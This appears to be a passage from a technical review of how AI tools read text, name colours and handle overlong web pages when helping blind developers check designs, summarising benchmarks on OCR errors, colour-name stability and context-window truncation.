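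In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how font size affects models' answers. They gave models 1,500 questions twice, once as text and once as an image of the text. GPT-5.2 answered 69.5% correctly from text and 57.8% from images, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 81.9% to 80.3%. The smaller GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 3.1 percentage points overall but 7.7 in a 9-point font. In preliminary tests on two other models, font sizes of 32 to 48 points worked best. At 64 points the benefit of larger text levelled off or reversed, perhaps because the lines broke more often.

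A model that answers a question in an image wrongly may still have read it correctly. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of arithmetic problems given as text but only 30.7% given as images. Its answers to the images averaged 32 characters, compared with 617 for the text, because it had stopped working through the problems. The researchers then trained it to give its usual step-by-step solutions to the images, without changing the image encoder, and its accuracy on them rose to 92.7%. The encoder must therefore already have been passing on enough of the text to solve most of the problems.

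So the overall gaps in VISTA-Bench probably overstate how much models misread. The extra loss at 9 points is better evidence of a reading problem, since only the size of the text had changed. Sun and colleagues saw a similar limit when they shrank their images. Most models maintained their accuracy until the resolution fell below half the original, then lost it quickly.

### Fluent text that is not on the page

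Learned language patterns can help a VLM read a blurred word, but they can also lead it to replace an unusual word with a likely one. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, tested this on Ancient Greek and Arabic. They altered characters in a text, printed the result clearly and asked five VLMs and two conventional OCR engines to transcribe it. A correct transcription would reproduce the altered text exactly, even where it made no sense.

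The measure was the character error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra characters per 100. In Greek, the alterations raised the median rate by 13 to 42 points for the VLMs but only by 3 to 6 for the conventional engines. In Arabic, the median rate rose by 11 to 26 points for the VLMs and by 3 to 6 for the conventional engines. Changing the word order made hardly any difference to either group.

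The VLMs may have replaced the text with more likely words, or unusual letter sequences may just have been harder for them to read. To investigate, Karamolegkou and colleagues compared how probable each token was with and without the image. When olmOCR-2-7B wrote a wrong but real Greek word, it relied less on the image than when it confused similar letters, which is consistent with replacing text with more likely words. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, so this explanation fits some models' mistakes better than others'.

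Some VLMs were as accurate as conventional engines, or more so. On real Greek scans, the VLM LightOnOCR-1B had the same median error rate, 4.1%, as Kraken, a conventional engine trained on such books. Tesseract, another conventional engine, did worse than most of the VLMs. But when VLMs got a word wrong, they were more likely than conventional engines to produce another real word, which is harder to notice than a garbled one. Some VLMs also repeated text endlessly, added formatting codes or put Latin letters into Arabic lines, none of which the conventional engines did.

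Newer and larger models make similar mistakes. Peng and colleagues describe models that invented plausible wording for unclear seals on documents, and others that switched to unrelated English when transcribing less common scripts. On a web page, models would be most likely to misread product codes, unusual names and typing errors. A blind developer who asked a VLM to proofread a screenshot might hear "accommodation" where she had typed "accomodation", and publish the mistake.

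### How common low-contrast text is

Low-contrast text is the most common accessibility fault that automatic tests find on the web. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation that tests the home pages of the top million websites every year, found text below the W3C minimum contrast on 79.1% of them. The average page had 29.6 instances. WebAIM's software examines the DOM after the browser has run scripts and applied styles, so it includes colours that are missing from the original HTML.

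WebAIM's figure for the share rose to 83.9% in 2026, according to both *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) and Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports that the average number of detected errors of all kinds also rose, from 51 to 56.1 per page.

*Colour Contrast on the Web* (Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez, 2026) audited archived home pages from the 500 sites that Common Crawl captures most often and found usable colour data for 240 of them. Of 4,327 different pairs of text and background colour, 40.9% had a contrast ratio below 4.5:1, and 79.6% of these sites had at least one such pair.

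The audit is rougher than WebAIM's survey. It did not load external stylesheets or render the pages, and if a CSS rule set a text colour without a background, it assumed the background was white. White text on a dark banner could therefore count as white on white. This probably explains why seven of the ten worst sites in its list have a lowest contrast ratio of exactly 1.0:1, which would mean invisible text.

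These percentages are not OCR failure rates, because W3C set its minimum contrast for people with reduced contrast sensitivity, and machines have different limits. Text with a grey value of 128 fails the standard at 3.9:1, but in the experiment by Ide and colleagues, Qwen2-VL copied no more decoys from it than from near-black text. Many of the failing pairs in the Common Crawl audit were also close to the threshold. Tiny black text passes the contrast standard but may still be too small to read. To estimate how often OCR misses text on real pages, researchers would need to know how faint and small the text is, and then run the OCR engine on it.

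### Remedies for the reading step

The most reliable remedy is to take the text from the DOM, which contains the exact characters whatever their colour or size. Liu and colleagues' comparison of two small models gives an idea of the possible gain. The models answered questions given as text, as an image, or as text extracted from the image by a separate OCR program.

| Form of the question | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
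|---|---|---|
| Original text | 59.1% | 59.3% |
| Image | 52.3% | 50.2% |
| Text from PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Text from DeepSeek-OCR | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Text from Tesseract | 33.2% | 35.4% |

Scores were 7 to 9 points higher with the original text than with the image, although part of that difference may come from fuller reasoning rather than better reading. A good OCR program recovered more than half of the loss, while Tesseract made the answers much worse. Sun and colleagues got mixed results when they had a model transcribe the image and then answer from its own transcript. On the arithmetic problems, this raised InternVL3-8B's score from 42.5% to 87.9% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 96.5% to 68.2%.

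DesignChecker uses OCR only to find where lines break. A script can instead read the rectangle around each line of text from the browser after layout. The tool would then need OCR only for words inside images and other content missing from the DOM, but it would have to exclude DOM text that the page hides.

If a tool has to use OCR, it can increase the contrast first. Suppose the text has a grey value of 240 on a white background of 255. Stretching the range from 240–255 to 0–255 turns the text black and leaves the background white. This loses nothing in an uncompressed screenshot, but in a compressed one it also magnifies any visual noise 17 times. If the page also contains black text, its range already starts at 0, so stretching the whole page at once fails and the tool has to work on one area at a time. Ide and colleagues recommend making text look more uniform before a VLM reads it, but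 they did not measure the benefit.

Enlarging helps with small text. Hawkeye enlarges every image threefold. On film frames with text of 20 pixels or less, its smaller version scored 14.2 points higher than the model it was built from, and its larger version scored 9.9 points higher than its own original. The original models ran without enlargement, so these gains combine the effects of enlarging and training. Tang and Shin also report that VLMs read much better when they can zoom in repeatedly, but this takes one to seven minutes per image. A tool that controls the browser can do better by zooming the page before taking the screenshot, so that the browser redraws the letters in finer detail, and then sending the image in pieces small enough not to be shrunk.

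Reducing guesswork has proved harder. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried M3ID, a method that favours words the image makes more likely. It lowered the median error rate of two Qwen models by 1 to 2 points in Greek but raised it by 3 to 8 points in Arabic. When a language model corrected the transcripts without seeing the page, results improved for four of seven systems in Greek but worsened for six of seven in Arabic. Hawkeye's training mostly stopped the model from repeating itself. When Tang and Shin excluded the runaway outputs, the share of invented words was about the same as before training.

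A tool can also let the model leave out text it cannot read. Tang and Shin told every model to return nothing if it could not make out any text. On frames with text of 20 pixels or less, GPT-5 returned nothing 14.5% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 7.4% and Kimi K2.6 6.5%. An empty answer is better than an invented one, but only if the tool turns it into a warning. The instruction also doesn't cover pages where the model can read the heading but not the caption. For web pages, the tool can find such omissions by comparing the OCR output with the DOM. If a visible paragraph is missing from the output, the tool can tell the developer that it could not check the length of those lines.

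## Experiments on naming colours and giving the same answer twice

A tool that reads every word on a page correctly can still mislead a blind developer about the page's colours. It can give a colour the wrong name, such as "green" for a purple. It can switch between two acceptable names, such as "light blue" and "pale blue", from one run to the next. Or it can use one name for two colours that she needs to tell apart. A test for one of these faults can miss the others. A model that calls every colour "blue" would pass a test that only checks whether its answers stay the same between runs.

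DesignChecker's prompt gives the name "Soft Pastel Blue" to two blues, rgb(168, 180, 255) and rgb(194, 206, 255). Their colour difference (ΔE) is about 17 by the 1976 formula and about 7.4 by ΔE2000, a later formula that corrects for the older one's poor fit to human vision, particularly among blues. Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* that researchers often treat a ΔE of about 1 as the smallest difference people notice in controlled conditions. A sighted visitor would therefore easily tell the two blues apart.

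### Six open models and 957 colour patches

Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed plain squares of colour to six open VLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a first test, the models had to name each of 330 standard colours with one word. The researchers compared the answers for 111 typical examples of basic colours with people's answers. They compared the answers for the full set with two computer models of human colour naming, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with people.

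In the main experiment, the models named 957 colours in their own words. Each model named every colour 100 times at its default temperature. The last column of the table counts the names that a model gave to at least one colour all 100 times.

| Model | Agreement, 111 typical colours | Agreement, all 330 colours | Names with a fully stable patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4.1V | 1.00 | 0.76–0.78 | 24 |
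| InternVL | 0.94 | 0.70–0.74 | 29 |
| JanusPro | 0.98 | 0.81 | 2 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.64–0.66 | 20 |
| Molmo | 0.98 | 0.82–0.83 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 2 |

The InternVL figures are for version 2.5 in the agreement columns and version 3 in the last column. The paper's text gives 94–98% accuracy on typical colours, but GLM4.1V scored 100%, and MiniCPM and Qwen2.5 scored below 94%.

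A model's agreement with people was quite separate from the stability of its answers. JanusPro agreed well with people but had only two names with a fully stable patch, meaning one that received 100 identical answers. MiniCPM had 20 such names despite agreeing least with people on the full set. The requirement of 100 identical answers is strict, and when Gomez-Villa and colleagues lowered it to 50, JanusPro had 37 names that met it and Qwen2.5 had 14.

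Some of the stability came from a small vocabulary. GLM4.1V and MiniCPM took more than 88% of their answers from 21 names that all the models used. GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues "blue", while Qwen2.5 distinguished "light blue" from "dark blue". A developer who used GLM4.1V would hear consistent names but might not learn that her button and its background were different blues.

Newer models can also give stable but wrong answers. Yue and colleagues showed eight VLMs, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, eight colour patches under five simulated kinds of light. The models ran at temperature zero and had to choose from 11 basic colour names. Depending on the model, a patch received its most frequent name under an average of 68% to 85% of the lights. Yet under standard daylight, no model gave more than three of the eight patches the reference name. Qwen3-VL-8B scored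 78% for stability partly because it answered "brown" for nearly every warm colour.

The reference names in this test came from a distance calculation, and nearly every model disagreed with them on the same yellow, purple and brown patches. Some of these "errors" may therefore be mistakes in the reference names. The test shows that a model can give the same wrong name each time, but eight patches are too few for a good estimate of how often this happens.

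The names models give also depend on the object that has the colour. When Gomez-Villa and colleagues put the same 957 colours on three-dimensional objects, Qwen2.5 used one of the 21 common names in 90% of its answers, compared with 55% for plain patches. InternVL3 added words like "light" or "dark" in about 54% of its answers for a sofa but only 6.4% for a cube. The number of colour names that all the models shared also varied with the language of the prompt: 21 in English, 22 in Chinese, 13 in Spanish and 6 in French.

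In another test, the researchers kept InternVL's image encoder and changed only the size of its language model. The share of common names was 73% with 1 billion parameters, 60% with 8 billion and 79% with 14 billion. The language model evidently strongly affects the name, even when the colour is shown as an image.

### Names from numbers instead of images

In DesignChecker, GPT-4 has to name colours from RGB numbers alone. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on almost the same task in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They gave it the hex codes of 330 standard colours and a list of 15 names to choose from. It named each colour ten times at a temperature of 0.7, with the list in a new order each time.

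The adjusted Rand index measures how similarly two sources sort colours into groups, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Compared with the same human answers in English, GPT-4 scored 0.59, while two laboratory data sets from people scored 0.73 and 0.75. GPT-4 overused "turquoise", which was its most frequent name for 46 colours, compared with 15 for people. Given the same hex codes, it divided the blues differently in Russian than in English, as Russian speakers do.

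In *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash name the same 330 colours from rgb numbers and from images. Its naming had a similarity score with English speakers' of 0.65 for numbers and 0.69 for images, where higher means more similar. Llama 3.3 70B, which accepts only text, scored 0.55 and made fewer distinctions between colours than English speakers do.

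Gemini's overall accuracy carried over fairly well from images to numbers. It may still have made different mistakes in each case, since two sets of names can have similar scores and disagree about many individual colours. The scores had a standard deviation of only 0.01 over ten runs, but each score is an average over 330 colours, so individual names may still have changed between runs. Neither study reports how often a single colour kept its name, which is what a developer would notice.

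The instability that Gomez-Villa and colleagues measured should carry over less well to DesignChecker, because they used default temperatures, which are usually much higher than DesignChecker's 0.2. The effect of sofas and cubes also doesn't apply to a bare rgb value.

By working from numbers, DesignChecker also avoids a task that VLMs do badly. *GenColorBench* (2025) asked seven VLMs for the name or hex code of the colour in computer-generated images of single objects. None got more than about 12% right, compared with 92% to 96% for a computed method. The colours came from long lists with many similar shades, so an everyday answer such as "light blue" could easily have failed to match the listed name. The Decoder's *Researchers introduce ColorBench to test color understanding in vision language models* reports that even the large models among 32 VLMs scored only moderately at reading colour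 values from images. A tool that has the CSS should use its numbers rather than ask a VLM to estimate them from a screenshot.

### Why a colour gets a new name

An LLM chooses each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At DesignChecker's temperature of 0.2, the power is 5.

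Suppose the model's original probabilities for the first word of a colour name are 60% for "light" and 40% for "soft" (invented figures):

0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.88

"Light" now has a probability of 88% and "soft" has 12%. Two runs will choose different words about 21% of the time (2 × 0.88 × 0.12). If a page has ten colours like this and the choices are independent, at least one name will change between two runs about 90% of the time. If the original split were 90% to 10%, the second word would appear only about 0.002% of the time. A low temperature therefore removes most of the variation, except where two names suit a colour almost equally well.

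At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, but its answer can still change. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two tokens are nearly tied, a difference this small can change which one the model picks as the first word of a colour name, and the rest of the name then follows from that word.

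The order changes because servers process requests from many users together, in batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) draws on work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab to explain that a calculation that is repeatable in one batch can give a different result in another. With a different batch size, the software may add the same numbers in a different order. The colour name a developer gets can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists other causes, such as a different graphics processor, a new driver or an updated software library.

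*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these effects on token probabilities across several models, processors and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, and it was similar across models. This fits the example above, where the answer was likely to change only for a colour with two strong candidate names.

Server operators can prevent this kind of variation. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab made the calculation independent of batch size, which slowed it somewhat. Another project, LLM-42, checks the output and redoes part of it where necessary, so the extra computation is mainly for requests that need repeatable answers. The developer of a small tool usually rents a model from a company and cannot make such changes.

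*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment that runs the same tasks in 12 hardware and software configurations and at three levels of numerical precision. A similar experiment could measure how consistently a model names colours. It would send the model the same few hundred RGB values many times, at busy and quiet hours, and count how many values receive more than one name.

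Besides chance and rounding, two other things can change the name a tool gives a colour. DesignChecker puts all of a page's colours in one prompt, so when a developer edits one colour, the prompt for the others changes too. A company can also replace the model, as Google did in 2026 when it withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A tool that names colours through such a service could start using new names without any change to its own code.

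### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably current models repeat a correct answer. The test has 544 questions, arranged in groups of four variants, that most people find easy. One group asks for the colours of particular letters in a picture of a sign. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models and calculated the chance of success under increasingly strict conditions.

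| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All four tries on all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, they got all 16 answers right in 86% of groups. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right in about 61% of groups (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because the errors are concentrated in a few questions.

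The middle columns show how much a model varies on the same question. For GPT-6 Luna, a small model, the chance of at least one correct answer in four tries is 24.5 percentage points higher than the chance of four correct answers. For GPT-6.2 Astra the gap is only 0.4 points. That model nearly always gets a question right every time or wrong every time, so asking it again would seldom expose a mistake. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half came from questions with mixed results.

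More reasoning helps only a little with colours. When Kelly and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort from low to high, the score for groups of questions about colour rose by only 4.9 points on average, compared with 28.5 for questions about following strict instructions.

These figures are not error rates for colour naming, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that at least one model had failed, and their colour questions use images. Each question also has a single correct answer, so a model's wording might vary far more than these scores suggest. For example, a model could call the same blue "pale" on one run and "light" on the next without being wrong.

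### Looking up the name in a fixed table

A tool can avoid variation altogether by taking the name from a fixed list. It calculates the distance from the page's colour to every colour on the list and uses the name of the nearest. With the named colours of CSS and plain rgb distance, the nearest to rgb(168, 180, 255) is `lightsteelblue`, or rgb(176, 196, 222):

√((176 − 168)² + (196 − 180)² + (222 − 255)²) = √1409 ≈ 37.5

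Every run will give the same answer, `lightsteelblue`, but it is a poor match. That name refers to a greyish blue, while the colour on the page is much more vivid and slightly violet.

A ΔE distance should do better, but a calculation for both "Soft Pastel Blue" values shows that the result depends on the formula.

| Distance | Nearest to rgb(168, 180, 255) | Nearest to rgb(194, 206, 255) |
|---|---|---|
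| Plain rgb | `lightsteelblue` (37.5) | `lightblue` (34.1) |
| ΔE, 1976 formula | `cornflowerblue` (17.4) | `lightsteelblue` (13.5) |
| ΔE2000 | `lightsteelblue` (8.3) | `lightsteelblue` (7.8) |

The 1976 formula returns `cornflowerblue`, which is clearly darker than the colour on the page. ΔE2000 gives a better match but returns the same name for both blues. Even its best matches differ from the original colours by about eight times the just noticeable difference, so the main weakness is the list of colour names, which has no pale, vivid blue.

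CSS names also have meanings that a listener wouldn't expect. `darkgray`, rgb(169, 169, 169), is lighter than `gray`, rgb(128, 128, 128). Any table of colour names has sharp borders. For example, rgb(180, 180, 180) is nearest to `darkgray`, but rgb(181, 181, 181) is nearest to `silver`. The ΔE between those two greys is about 0.4, so a developer would hear a new name for a change too small to see.

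A longer list gives closer matches. *ColorGPT* (2025), a study of colour recommendation, takes names for hex codes from a list by the web comic xkcd, whose author collected them in an online survey. By plain rgb distance, the nearest xkcd name to rgb(168, 180, 255) is "pastel blue", 12.6 away, and the nearest to rgb(194, 206, 255) is "light periwinkle", 8.6 away. The two blues now have different names, and one of them is almost the name that GPT-4's prompt suggested.

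But a list of more than 900 names has more boundaries between names, so a small shift in the measured colour is more likely to change the answer. It also includes names such as "macaroni and cheese" that mean little to someone who has never seen the colour. Huh and Pavel had rejected existing lists partly because of names like these.

In *Colour in Translation*, Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 70,052 answers from speakers of five languages or varieties of English, who named 600 colours in their own words. They then worked out the smallest set of names that covers the whole range of colours, which has 47 names in American English, 32 in British English, 32 in Greek and 27 in French. The 11 basic colour names that many computer models use are therefore too few for ordinary speech. As a compromise, a tool could use the smallest set for each language, although even 47 names would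 give many visibly different colours the same name.

The tool can catch those cases by calculating the ΔE2000 between colours on a page that share a name. If the value is well above 1, it can add a description of the difference. For the two pastel blues, it could call the second "the same blue, but lighter", since lightness is part of the ΔE calculation.

### Stored names and spoken numbers

A developer who prefers an LLM's more natural colour names can have the tool store them. The LLM names each colour the first time it appears, and the tool saves the name with the rgb value. After that, the tool reads out the saved name regardless of temperature, server load or model version. This cache keeps the names of unedited colours from changing, but it also preserves a bad name until someone corrects it. It doesn't help with small edits, because rgb(168, 180, 255) and rgb(169, 180, 255) are separate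 entries and the LLM may name them differently.

A tool can read out a colour's value along with its name, as DesignChecker often does. This takes almost no extra effort, works with any of these methods, and lets users distinguish two colours that share a name. ColorGPT similarly combines a colour word with its hex code.

The numbers also matter when someone has to turn a name back into a colour. In *ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026), a language model guessed colours from 1,000 descriptions that people had submitted to a website. Its guesses were on average 42 ΔE units (1976 formula) from the recorded colours. Many descriptions were fanciful, such as "dreamy kiss", so guesses from plain names should be closer, but even a plain name covers a range of colours.

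Words for the size of a change are just as imprecise. When Loyola and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to make colours "a little", "somewhat" or "much" redder, the typical changes were about 1, 7 and 76 units. A developer who asked for "much redder" could get a completely different colour, but hearing the new value would at least tell her how much it had changed.

Numbers are less useful for judging a colour. Huh and Pavel interviewed a blind developer who used a screen-reader add-on that turns RGB values into sound. The add-on let him confirm that a change had taken effect, but it didn't help him make decisions.

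## Experiments on input that is too long for the model

A tool can describe a colour correctly only if it receives the CSS rule that sets the colour. On a long page, that rule may not reach the model. Newer models accept far more than DesignChecker's limit of about 8,100 tokens, but some pages are too long even for them. Tools and providers that shorten a page to fit don't always warn the user.

### Refusals and silent cuts

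Tools usually reach a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a company's servers. Some APIs refuse a request that is too long, which is safer than shortening it. According to *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, models from Claude Sonnet 3.7 onwards return an error when the input and the planned reply together exceed the context window, instead of silently truncating. OpenAI's Responses API also refuses overlong requests by default, according to *Module*, a reference page for the company's Ruby library.

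A tool can exceed the limit even when it sends little text itself. In the forum thread *Responses API*, a developer reports getting the error "Your input exceeds the context window of this model" in an app with short messages and 7,000 characters of instructions. The developer suspected that the rest of the input came from earlier messages or search results, both of which OpenAI's service adds automatically.

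OpenAI also offers a setting called `auto`, which shortens the input instead of refusing it. The Ruby page describes it as dropping items from the beginning of the conversation, but OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, a page for the Java library, describes it as dropping them from the middle. A tool's author would need to know which is true, because cutting the beginning could remove the instructions or the first stylesheet, while cutting the middle could leave a normal opening and ending, making the gap harder to notice.

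In March 2026, a developer found that `auto` was also shortening inputs that were within the model's limit. In the forum thread *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a second user reproduced the fault with a text of 136,958 tokens. With `auto` on, OpenAI's counter gave 72,002 tokens, although another participant put the maximum input of the model, GPT-5.2, at 272,000. When the second user split the text into two messages of 350,000 characters each, the counter gave the full count. The truncation therefore seems to affect any single message of more than about 70,000 tokens, and a tool could easily send a page's code as one such message.

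The first developer's request succeeded and returned a normal answer, so the token count was the only sign that the input had been cut. One participant thought there was a small chance that the count was wrong and the model had received all of the test text. If the count was right, the model received barely half of it. In another thread, *Documentation issues*, a developer asked OpenAI to add a truncation warning to its responses.

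The reply can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* describes a label, `model_context_window_exceeded`, which marks replies that Claude stopped writing because it had reached the limit. A tool that ignores the label could present a partial reply as complete. In the thread *How do the models handle input sizes over the context window length?*, a user reports that one of OpenAI's interfaces billed for 100 tokens of a GPT-4o reply but delivered only 20.

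Chat and coding programs have their own ways of handling input that is too long. A Claude user whose message is too long sees an error that suggests attaching fewer or smaller files, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude error messages*. For some paying users, Claude summarises earlier messages when a conversation approaches the limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, retries a refused request with less room for the reply and, if that fails, condenses the conversation. A summary might keep that a site has a blue palette but lose the exact colour values.

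Programs that run an open model on a developer's computer have their own limits and settings. The developer can test such a program by putting a different made-up word at the beginning, middle and end of a text that is too long for the model, then asking the model to repeat all three.

### A stylesheet that does not fit

In this invented example, a tool has a window of 8,192 tokens. It sends the model a page's code and a colour palette, and asks for a complete revised stylesheet.

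| Part | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Instructions | 600 |
| Palette | 100 |
| HTML | 2,400 |
| CSS | 3,000 |
| Reply | 3,000 |
| Total | 9,100 |

The 6,100-token input fits on its own, but the input and reply together exceed the limit by 908 tokens. If the tool sends the request anyway and the provider accepts it, 2,092 tokens remain for the reply, which then stops about 70% of the way through the stylesheet. A developer who replaced her old file with this incomplete one would lose the styles in the last 30%.

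The tool could instead shorten the CSS. This also shortens the reply, so removing 454 tokens is enough:

600 + 100 + 2,400 + 2 × 2,546 = 8,192

That is only 15% of the stylesheet, but the end of a stylesheet often contains rules that override earlier ones. For example:

```css
.note { color: #999999; }
/* about 2,500 tokens of other rules */
.note { color: #595959; }
```

When two rules are otherwise equal, the browser applies the later one, so the page displays the notes in #595959, a dark grey with a contrast of 7:1 on white. If the tool cuts off the last rule, the model receives only #999999, which has a contrast of 2.85:1. The developer would then get unnecessary advice to darken the notes.

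The result would be worse if the two colours were swapped, because the model would receive the dark grey and approve it. A blind developer would then hear no warning that visitors were seeing the pale one.

Cutting off the beginning causes a different problem because many stylesheets define their colours once at the top, as in `--text: #595959`, and later rules refer to them as `var(--text)`. Without the definition, the model receives only the variable name and not the colour value.

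A tool can avoid both problems by reading each element's computed style, which is the result after the browser has applied all the rules. A line such as "note: text #595959, background #ffffff" takes at most a few dozen tokens and includes any override.

### How long real pages are

*Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) gives a range for the raw code of a page, often 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, but did not measure it. *Beyond Pixels* (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025) estimated the length of 52 saved pages from their file sizes. The average was about 140,000 tokens in one table and 112,000 in another. The shortest 5% had up to about 13,400 tokens, and even most of these would have been too long for DesignChecker. The longest 5% had at least 498,000. *Co-Scraper* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a research collection in which the longest page had 219,000 tokens and the site with the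 longest pages averaged 91,000 per page.

Anthropic's guide for the Claude 4.6 generation lists a standard window of 200,000 tokens and a test version with 1 million for some customers. Participants in the thread about `auto` say GPT-5.2 has a window of 400,000 tokens, of which the input can take up 272,000. The average page that Schiepanski and Piël measured would fit into any of these windows, but the longest 5% would need the million-token one. Their figures leave out stylesheets in separate files, which a design tool would have to add.

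### Selecting lines instead of cutting blindly

Most experiments on shortening pages involve web agents, programs that click and type on websites for a user. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison with cutting text without regard to its content. Its agent works from the accessibility tree, the browser's description of a page for screen readers, which is about a tenth as long as the DOM. A small LLM receives the user's task and the tree with numbered lines, and returns the ranges of lines to keep. A program deletes the rest and notes how many lines it removed. GPT-4.1 then chooses the next action.

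| Input to GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed in WorkArena (330) | Tasks completed in WebArena (381) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the whole tree | 53.6% | 36.5% |
| First 5,000 tokens | 44.5% | 29.1% |
| Lines chosen by GPT-4.1-mini | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| Lines chosen by GPT-5-mini | 53.2% | 39.6% |

Cutting off everything after 5,000 tokens lowered the agent's score by 9 percentage points on one benchmark and 7 on the other. With GPT-5-mini as the selector, the agent did about as well as with the whole tree, although the selector had removed 61% of the text in WorkArena and 53% in WebArena. Each result has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, so the small gain in WebArena could be due to chance.

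The selector's instructions affected how often the agent succeeded. On 114 WebArena tasks, its success rate was 52.6% when the selector had to keep lines of uncertain relevance, but only 39.5% when it just had to pick the relevant ones. With a keyword search over small pieces of text, the success rate in WorkArena was only 45.8%. Doubling the size of the pieces raised it to 53.3%, but the search then removed only 32% of the tree. Kerboua and colleagues suggest that the search discarded text that the agent needed to understand the page but that the task didn't mention.

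Schiepanski and Piël tried to shrink the whole page evenly. Their program, D2Snap, merges nested containers, drops attributes it ranks as unimportant and keeps the most central sentences of long texts, but leaves buttons and links in place. GPT-4o had to name the elements a user should click or fill in next. Two software engineers had marked the right answers on the 52 pages.

GPT-4o succeeded on 42% of the 52 pages when given their raw code, 73% when D2Snap had reduced them to an average of 21,000 tokens, and 67% when given screenshots with numbered boxes around the controls. With so few pages, the difference between 73% and 67% could easily be chance. The gain over raw code is much larger, but it may come entirely from making the pages fit, because the raw code of 22 pages exceeded GPT-4o's context window. If those 22 all counted as failures, GPT-4o succeeded with raw code on 22 of the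 other 30, which is also 73%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prune4Web*, avoid giving the model the full page at all. The model receives one step of a task, such as "Find the destination field", and suggests keywords with weights. An ordinary program then searches the page and adds up points for every match:

points = keyword weight × quality of the match × importance of the attribute

Elements get more points for exact matches than for partial ones, and more for matches in visible text than in class names. A model then picks one of the 20 highest-scoring elements. On 1,101 test steps, a small model trained for the task found the right element 88.3% of the time, compared with 46.8% when it received the original HTML.

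If the shortlist omits the right element, the second model cannot choose it. The trained model's keywords put the right element among the top 20 in 97.5% of cases, compared with 85.6% for GPT-4o's. The test gave every model a correct description of the step. In a trial on live websites, the method raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 26.3% to 31.6% and left GPT-4o's at 42.1%. Zhang and colleagues mention 30 tasks, but these percentages fit 19 tasks, in which case GPT-4o-mini completed only one more task with the method.

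*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a commercial browser agent in which a small model also selects which parts of the accessibility tree to keep. This reduced the main model's input from 10,000 tokens per step to between 500 and 1,000. The main model sometimes had to request missing parts, which raised the number of actions from 38 to 51, but the total cost still fell by 57%. It can make these requests because the agent leaves a marker where it has removed something, such as "refs 1001-5000 trimmed". Without a marker, the model would have no sign that anything was missing.

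### Splitting a page into parts

A tool can also send the whole page in several requests. Peters, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Automated DOM-Level Resolution of Web Performance*, used this method with nine models on 15 popular home pages. They divided each page into 2 to 17 parts of at most 15,000 tokens each. The models had to fix problems that Google's testing tool Lighthouse had found, and a program then put the edited parts back together.

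Peters and colleagues sized the parts to fit the models' output limit rather than the context window, because the models had to return each part in full. GPT-4o-mini could write only about 16,000 tokens at a time, and they left 1,000 of these for additions. When they reassembled the unedited parts, the result was identical to the original page, so the splitting had not lost any text.

All nine models removed every search-engine and accessibility problem Lighthouse had found. A model can often fix these faults without knowing the rest of the page, for example by adding a missing image description. Five of the nine models made visual stability worse, meaning that elements jumped around more while a page loaded. Peters and colleagues traced some of this to duplicated files and to changed class names that no longer matched the CSS.

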